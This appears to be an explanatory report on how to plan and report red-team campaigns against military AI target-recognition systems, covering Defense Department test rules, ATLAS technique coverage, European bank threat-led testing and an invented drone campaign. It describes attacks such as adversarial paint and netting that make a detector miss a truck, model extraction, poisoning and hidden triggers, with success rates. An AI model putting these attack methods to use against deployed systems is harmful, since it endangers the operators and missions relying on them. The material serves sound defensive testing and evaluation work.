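Manual 5000.101 is more specific about attacks on AI. Survivability tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". The glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system or make it produce inaccurate results, which covers a painted truck. Interrogation means querying the system to get information from it. Testers must also consider how an enemy could attack the data, the model and the sensors.

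This is a short checklist, and a team could satisfy its wording by attempting each of the four named attacks once. The Department of Defense does not specify a number of trials or an acceptable success rate for enemy attacks. It does require statistical analysis and scientific rigour, and it refers testers to several other manuals for detailed procedures.

The manual requires the operational test agency, the independent organisation that runs these tests for a military service, to define what would make its testing adequate. It gives two examples of data measures. The first is how similar the test images are to the training images. The second is whether the combinations of features found in the field, such as snow with a partly hidden vehicle, also occur in the test images. Both measure coverage of the conditions under which testers tried the system, so a large and varied set of ordinary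 images can score well on both without including any attacks.

The Department of Defense also requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from the developer, so the developer can't train the model on the examples used to score it. The rule in the department's manual doesn't cover red-team attacks, although keeping some attacks secret would serve the same purpose.

In the drone example, the team excluded six techniques from its denominator because the contractor withheld the training data. Under Manual 5000.101, the programme manager must ensure that operational and live-fire testers can get the training data and the model's technical specifications. For cyber developmental tests, Manual 5000.103 calls for contract terms that give the government access to the contractor's facilities, development environments and test laboratories. The contractor's refusal therefore looks like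 a contract problem for the programme office to solve rather than a good reason to leave the techniques out.

Operational plans must also explain when and how often engineers train the model, and how changes in performance relate to earlier tests. The programme manager must set criteria for retesting the system after it enters service. A team that retrains a model but reports coverage from last year's tests would need to show why those results still apply.

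### Searching for the worst case

The 2025 guidebook comes closest to recommending the adaptive tests described earlier. It treats average and worst-case performance as separate questions that may need different methods. Testers can often estimate average performance with design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for choosing a limited number of test conditions and estimating results between them. But a small change to an input can make a learned model behave very differently, so a serious failure may lie between two conditions that both gave good results.

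To test for the worst case, the Department of Defense recommends red-teaming in sequence, using each result to choose the next test. It suggests automated search for inputs that make the model fail, and notes that existing tools need an accredited simulation. It also warns that covering arrays, like the nine attack chains described earlier, may not capture the full range of a model's behaviour. For example, a team might fly the drone over a painted truck at 200 and 400 metres and find that the model detects the truck both times. An automated search in simulation could then look for a height in between at which the model misses the truck, and the team could fly the drone at that height to check the result.

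In its discussion of integrating AI into larger systems, the guidebook lists poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks. It recommends creating a threat model for the whole system, building test cases from it, and using automated tests to find new vulnerabilities. Its sections on performance and risk do not specify what share of techniques testers should try. As of February 2025, the department planned to cover AI-specific cyber risks in detail in the third version of a separate cyber testing guidebook.

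### Where a percentage could still enter

As written, the rules already address much of the checklist criticism, since they put mission effects first, ask for combined evidence on chains and require reports to disclose white cards. The pressure to report a coverage percentage comes mainly from how programmes buy and schedule tests. The discussion below is an inference from the rules, not a finding about particular contracts.

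Under Manual 5000.103, cyber requirements must be measurable and testable. Contractors deliver test plans, data and reports with specified contents, and a matrix that traces each requirement to evidence. None of these includes a coverage percentage. But a contracting officer has to decide whether the contractor has done the work, and "exercise at least 80% of applicable ATLAS techniques" is much easier to check than "account for the most dangerous course of action". Once the contract includes the 80% requirement, the contractor has a reason to choose the cheapest techniques that meet it.

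The Department of Defense warns about similar mistakes in its guidebook, using the example of a contractor that builds a chemical-attack detector under a contract that rewards a high probability of detection. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. The department also cautions that finalising evaluation criteria too early can interfere with the repeated cycles of design and testing that machine learning needs. Both warnings apply to a technique-coverage percentage that a programme office chooses before anyone knows where the system is weak.

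Contract wording can also affect what the red team can try. According to the guidebook, standard clauses on "data" may not cover the data used to train and test a model, and standard clauses on "software" may not cover the model itself. If an office relies on those clauses, its team might be unable to attempt poisoning or full-access evasion. If those techniques are then counted as not "applicable", the coverage percentage might hide the contracting mistake.

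Automation may add to the pressure. Under Manual 5000.101, testers are to automate as much as possible, including security tests. Some red-teaming tools already label their tests with ATLAS entries, so they can produce a coverage figure with almost no extra work. That figure can end up on the first page of a report without anyone deciding that it is important.

Time and staff are short as well. The Department of War refers to "limited testing periods" and wants attackers and defenders to collaborate so they use the time well. It also tells programmes to plan early for test teams that are scarce and in high demand, and for test sites that take a long time to arrange.

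Suppose the drone's red team has the test range for ten days and needs half a day for each separate technique. It can try 20 of the 28 techniques and report 71% coverage. If it instead spends six days on the hidden-trigger chain, which uses four techniques, it has time for eight others and reports 43%. The second plan fits Manual 5000.103 better if the working group has ranked the hidden trigger as the most dangerous attack, but an office that compares percentages would prefer the first.

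## Planning and reporting a campaign with several measures

Even if the office accepts the plan with 43% coverage, its red team has good reasons to keep a list of techniques. People who defend catalogs mostly defend the list, so much of the criticism of the percentage does not apply to their arguments.

### The case for catalogs

A catalog gives people in different organisations the same names for attacks. If the drone's contractor and government testers both label their tests with ATLAS entries, the programme office can compare the two records and notice that nobody has combined the poisoning and evasion attacks.

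A list also makes omissions visible. In Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?*, Jon Baker, who co-founded MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense and now works for the testing company AttackIQ, says he thinks heatmaps show gaps reasonably well, even if they don't show depth. He advises treating ATT&CK as "a floor, not a ceiling". A minimum matters most when the team is weak, because testers who know only how to print patterns will try nothing else unless they have to try every applicable entry or explain in writing why they didn't.

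Catalogs also help with repeat testing. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), testers could use frameworks such as ATT&CK to structure and automate much of what they now call AI red teaming, though true red teaming also needs inventive thinking. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that automates some of this work. For each attack, it stores the hostile input, the response, the score and the method, adds any matching ATLAS categories, and links to the full exchange. With similar records, a contractor could run regression tests, repeating the same attacks on every new version of the drone's model to see whether retraining had reopened an old weakness.

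*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) goes further and treats coverage as the main aim of AI red teaming, where coverage means a comprehensive view of the harm a system could do. That aim is reasonable, but a team can't achieve it by testing every technique in a catalog, because no catalog includes every attack.

All of these uses need a list with a status next to each entry, and none needs a percentage.

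Percentages are useful when somebody can count the whole population and its members are similar. The WA Government's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, guidance for agencies in Western Australia, has security teams calculate coverage as the share of their equipment that they can search for signs of attack. A drone programme could similarly report the share of its aircraft that run the tested model, or the share of regression tests that it repeated after retraining. A test manager can also use the percentage of techniques tested to track progress through a fixed list, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of security.

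### A campaign in seven steps

| Step | What to choose | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the mission effects | Which failures in the field matter, and how many are acceptable | Every effect concerns the model and none concerns the crew |
| 2. Mark the catalog entries | Which apply, which don't, and why | Many exclusions have the same vague reason, such as "out of scope" |
| 3. Run a broad scripted sweep | How many trials each technique gets, and what instructions the testers get | The attacks fail even against an unprotected model |
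| 4. Choose techniques for depth | Where to spend most of the remaining trials | The techniques with the most trials are also the cheapest to try |
| 5. Build chains | Which sequences to run, and where to allow white cards | Every chain stops at the same step, and nobody tests the later ones |
| 6. Run an adaptive round | Which attacks to revise, with what access and budget | The team gives up after one failure |
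| 7. Retest the fixes | Who attacks the repaired system, and how | The testers use only the attack that the contractor has just trained against |

The mission effects come first because they determine what counts as success in every later step. For the drone, "the crew fails to report a vehicle" is a better choice than "the model's accuracy falls", since an enemy gains little from lower accuracy if the crew still sees the vehicle on the screen. The office should also set its limit before anyone sees a result. In this example, it requires 95% confidence that the crew will miss an attacked vehicle in fewer than 10% of passes.

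When marking the catalog, the team needs a third status, "blocked", between applicable and excluded. It should give this status to the attacks on the withheld training data and name whoever could unblock them. Baker notes that some techniques are impractical to test because they require physical access or could destroy something. These are fair reasons for not running a trial, but they may not stop an enemy.

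Before the sweep, the team should run some of its attacks on an unprotected model that those attacks are known to fool. If the attacks fail there, the equipment or the scoring is probably at fault. Without this check, the team could mistake a broken test for a strong defence.

Instructions can affect the results more than a test manager might expect. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including length and whether they defined harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions for each of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran every attack against five language models, for a total of 22,500 runs.

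Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because these features came with the five original texts and the researchers didn't vary them separately.

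The same problem can easily arise with vision systems, though they may respond differently from language models. A team told to fool the detector with paint will not find out that netting works better. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't rule out harms it didn't test for, and that success rates can't be interpreted without the instructions testers were given. The drone team should therefore attach its instructions to the report.

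For the fourth step, the cyber working group should help choose which techniques get more trials, since testers have an interest in picking quick ones. The group can also rank the chains. Nine chains may be enough to include every pair of techniques, as in the earlier example, but if one chain is clearly the most dangerous, the team should run it first. The team should also agree in advance on a white card for each step likely to stop it. In the adaptive round, the team gets the time and access that the expected enemy would have, then tests the final version of each attack with fresh trials.

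The last step is easy to neglect because people want to finish. Rowe, in *Bank of England on cyber defences*, quotes the bank's warning that quick remediation "often leaves underlying weaknesses unaddressed". For the drone, a quick fix would be to retrain the model on the one pattern that fooled it. The retest should use that pattern to check the repair, and a new pattern of the same kind to check that the repair works more widely. Unless the office reserves trials for the retest at the start, the campaign may end with promised fixes that nobody has tested.

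### How European regulators test banks

Financial regulators in Europe already have a red-teaming procedure that starts from what the organisation has to protect. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes tests in which a red team attacks a bank's live systems as likely attackers would. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial institutions to run such threat-led tests. Significant institutions must run them at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which closely follows the TIBER-EU procedure.

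The bank first lists its critical or important functions, those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, its services or its ability to meet legal obligations. It must give a reason for leaving any of them out of the test. For each system that supports a chosen function, it sets at least one flag, an objective for the testers such as altering the system's data.

An outside threat intelligence company then studies who might attack the bank and how, and proposes scenarios. A small control team at the bank knows about the test, and its leader selects at least three of the scenarios. Together, these must include a loss of service, corrupted data and a leak of confidential information. One may use a speculative attack not based on a known threat.

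The testers have at least 12 weeks to reach the flags, and the bank's defenders don't know they are being tested. The ECB expects testers to look for another way to the flag when they meet an obstacle. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a leg-up, such as a login or information about a system, and must record it. A leg-up is much like a white card, but the control team should not hand over the flag itself or switch off a security control.

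The testers report which flags they reached or missed, which attack paths and techniques worked or failed, and which leg-ups they received. The defenders report what they detected, and both sides then replay the attack together. For each shortcoming, the bank must identify the root cause, propose a fix, set an expected completion date and name the staff responsible. Finally, the authority attests that the test followed the rules. Its attestation includes the length of the active phase and any functions in scope that the testers did not test. The test has no pass or fail result, and the European Commission does not require a percentage of techniques in any of these documents.

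A weapon or sensor programme could copy much of this procedure. Excluding a function is harder to hide than excluding a technique, because an office that decides not to test "finding vehicles under trees" has to say so in words that a commander understands. If a separate intelligence team writes the scenarios, the testers can't choose the enemy whose methods they know best. The speculative scenario would suit an attack that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has seen an army use.

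Other parts would need to change. A programme office can't let testers blind drones during real operations, and it will probably have less intelligence on attacks against military AI than banks have on cybercrime. One captured flag proves that an attack path exists, which may be reason enough to close it. But a vehicle detector makes some mistakes without any attack, so testers need to make repeated passes and compare the results with those for ordinary paint. A three-year interval would be far too long for a model that engineers retrain every eight weeks. The ECB calls its tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". Above all, the programme office has to decide whether to field the system, so it needs a limit that the system can fail to meet.

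Britain has a similar scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describes it as highly effective, but the Bank is praising its own scheme, and finding weaknesses doesn't prove that tested firms suffer fewer break-ins. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the tests still find gaps in basic defences, such as poor software updating and weak identity controls. These findings are useful, but a good checklist could probably have revealed many of them at lower cost, which supports running the scripted sweep before the expensive scenarios.

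### A one-page report

Here is an invented report on a 300-trial campaign against the target-recognition system. The team has finished the first six steps and is waiting for the contractor's fixes.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Configuration | 8 techniques tried on the fielded camera, computer and model, and 12 only on a surrogate |
| Catalog | ATLAS data version 5.1.0: 84 techniques, not counting sub-techniques |
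| Tried | 20 of 28 applicable techniques (71%) |
| Not tried | 8 techniques: 3 need ground-station software that arrived late, 2 need radio signals that the test range forbids, 2 ranked lowest for harm to the mission, and 1 needs months of service |
| Blocked | 6 further techniques, because the contractor withheld the training data. Counting them makes coverage 59% |
| Excluded | 40 techniques that don't apply and 10 that belong to the separate cyber test |
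| Adaptation | The model missed the truck in 1 of 20 passes with a published pattern, and in 14 of 40 after two revisions. With ordinary paint, it missed the truck in 1 of 40 |
| Mission effect | The crew failed to report the truck in 9 of the 40 final passes (23%). In the other 5 passes that the model missed, the crew saw the truck on the screen |
| Chains | 9 attempted, 2 completed |
| White cards | 1: the test controller supplied the model after the team failed 19 times to take it from a drone's computer. Both completed chains depend on this |
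| Main unknown | Whether an enemy could plant a hidden trigger in the training data |
| Retest | None yet. The office has reserved 80 further passes |

The results for each technique, leaving out the chain tests, are:

| Technique | Tested on | Successes | True rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade the model with a painted pattern | Fielded system | 14 of 40 after adaptation | about 20% to 50% |
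| Take the model from a drone's computer | Fielded system | 0 of 19 | at most 15% |
| Replace the model during a software update | Fielded system | 0 of 29 | at most 9.8% |
| Flood the system with false targets | Fielded system | 0 of 29 | at most 9.8% |
| 4 others | Fielded system | 0 of 3 each | at most 63% each |
| 4 preparatory techniques, such as copying a model from its answers | Surrogate | 3 of 3 each | at least 37% each |
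| 8 others | Surrogate | 0 of 3 each | at most 63% each |

Each chain begins with a source of information, which the team uses to design an attack. The team then prepares a truck and flies the drone over it. A chain is complete if the model misses the truck in at least a quarter of the passes.

| Source of the design | Paint | Netting | Printed roof sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published designs | 1 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
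| A similar public model | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The drone's own model (white card) | 14 of 40 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The team needed the white card because it never managed to steal the model. That failure should not reassure officials much, because an enemy needs to steal the model only once and can then use it to design every later attack. If the true chance is 15% for each captured drone, the highest rate consistent with the 19 failures, an enemy with ten captured drones has an 80% chance of getting the model from at least one. The office would learn more from further attempts to extract the model than from more flights over painted trucks.

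Five passes are too few to estimate a chain's success rate precisely. An attack chain that produced no misses could still have a true success rate of up to 45%. Netting succeeded in 3 of 5 passes, which shows that the attack can work, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

### Equal coverage, different decisions

Suppose a second contractor offers a rival system, and the same red team runs the same plan against it. The rival's results are also invented.

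| | First system | Rival system |
|---|---|---|
| Exercised coverage | 71% | 71% |
| Model missed the truck, published pattern | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Model missed the truck, after adaptation | 14 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Model missed the truck, ordinary paint | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Crew failed to report the truck | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Chains completed | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The first system clearly fails to meet the 10% limit. The office should hold it back until the contractor has fixed the weakness and the red team has retested it, or restrict it to places where the enemy is unlikely to have the model. With the rival, the crew had no failures in 40 passes, which gives an upper bound of 7.2%, so the rival meets the limit for this attack. The office could prepare to field the rival, provided its contractor hands over the training data and the six blocked techniques produce no serious failure.

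The difference between these systems appeared only when the team revised its attack. The published pattern fooled each model once in 20 passes, so it could not distinguish them, and coverage could not have done so either.

### Questions to ask about any report

Baker suggests asking security vendors which techniques they cover and on which platforms, how and when they checked, what "covered" means in practice, and why they chose those techniques. Officials can adapt these for a red team's report, but they also need to ask about the attacks themselves:

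1. Which failure in the field did the team try to cause, and who chose it?
2. Which version of the system did the team attack, and what has changed since?
3. Which catalog version and counting rule did the team use?
4. Which applicable techniques has nobody tried, and who could make those tests possible?
5. How many independent trials did each technique get, and how high could its success rate still be?
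6. How often does the same failure happen without an attack?
7. Which attacks did the team revise, and with how much time and access?
8. Which chains did the team run from start to finish, and where did the others stop?
9. What did each white card provide, and had the team tried to get it unaided?
10. What instructions did the testers receive, and who employs them?
11. Who has attacked the fixes with anything other than the original attack?
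12. What result would have led the team to advise against fielding the system?

An official with time for only one question should ask for the team's worst result and what an enemy would need to repeat it.

### Where several measures can mislead

People can game these measures too. A contractor wants attacks to fail, while a red team looking for more work may want them to succeed.

| Measure | How somebody could game it | Check |
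|---|---|---|
| Mission effect | Choose a failure that almost never happens, or one that happens all the time | Let military users choose it before the test |
| Upper bound | Repeat one easy pass many times | Require different days, vehicles and copies of the attack |
| Chains completed | Count very short chains, or use white cards for the hard steps | Fix the start and end of each chain in the plan |
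| Success after adaptation | Assign inexperienced testers, or stop early | Give a second team the same budget |

Comparing programmes is difficult even when everyone reports honestly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines success rates for attacks on language models. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts at each goal, while the older method's score counted only one final response. An attack that works in 1% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. Two drone reports would be similarly hard to compare if one counted the best of many passes and the other counted every pass.

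Scoring errors can also make equal systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge scores 80% of the responses correctly for both. Because the judge makes different mistakes on each system, it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. If software decides from the drone's video whether the model found the truck, people should check a sample of the software's decisions for each system.

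Separate programmes will usually also have different mission effects, enemies and chains. An office that needs to compare two programmes could run the same regression tests on both their systems, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring rules.

Using several measures also takes more testing. For instance, 140 of the 300 trials went to one painted pattern. A longer report also lets each side quote the result that suits it. The contractor can cite the 0 of 29 for replacing the model, while a critic can cite the 3 of 5 for netting. Combining the measures into a single score would bring back the problem of choosing weights. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials make better fielding decisions with such a report.

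When time is short, the office should drop the coverage target first. In the invented campaign, 12 techniques had three trials each and no successes. Leaving them out would save 36 trials and reduce coverage from 71% to 29%, without changing any finding about the truck. If the team could exchange 35 of those trials for passes, it could double the number for each of the seven chains that had only five, and the upper bound for a chain with no misses would fall from 45% to 26%. The exchange would rarely be one for one, because laboratory trials usually cost less than flights. The 12 techniques should stay on the list, marked as untested. Early in development, when breadth is worth more, the office should keep the sweep and postpone some of the deeper tests.

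The office should next cut the less dangerous chains, then the extra trials of attacks that would do little harm. It should keep the list of untested techniques, which takes only desk work, and at least one adaptive attack aimed at the most harmful mission effect.
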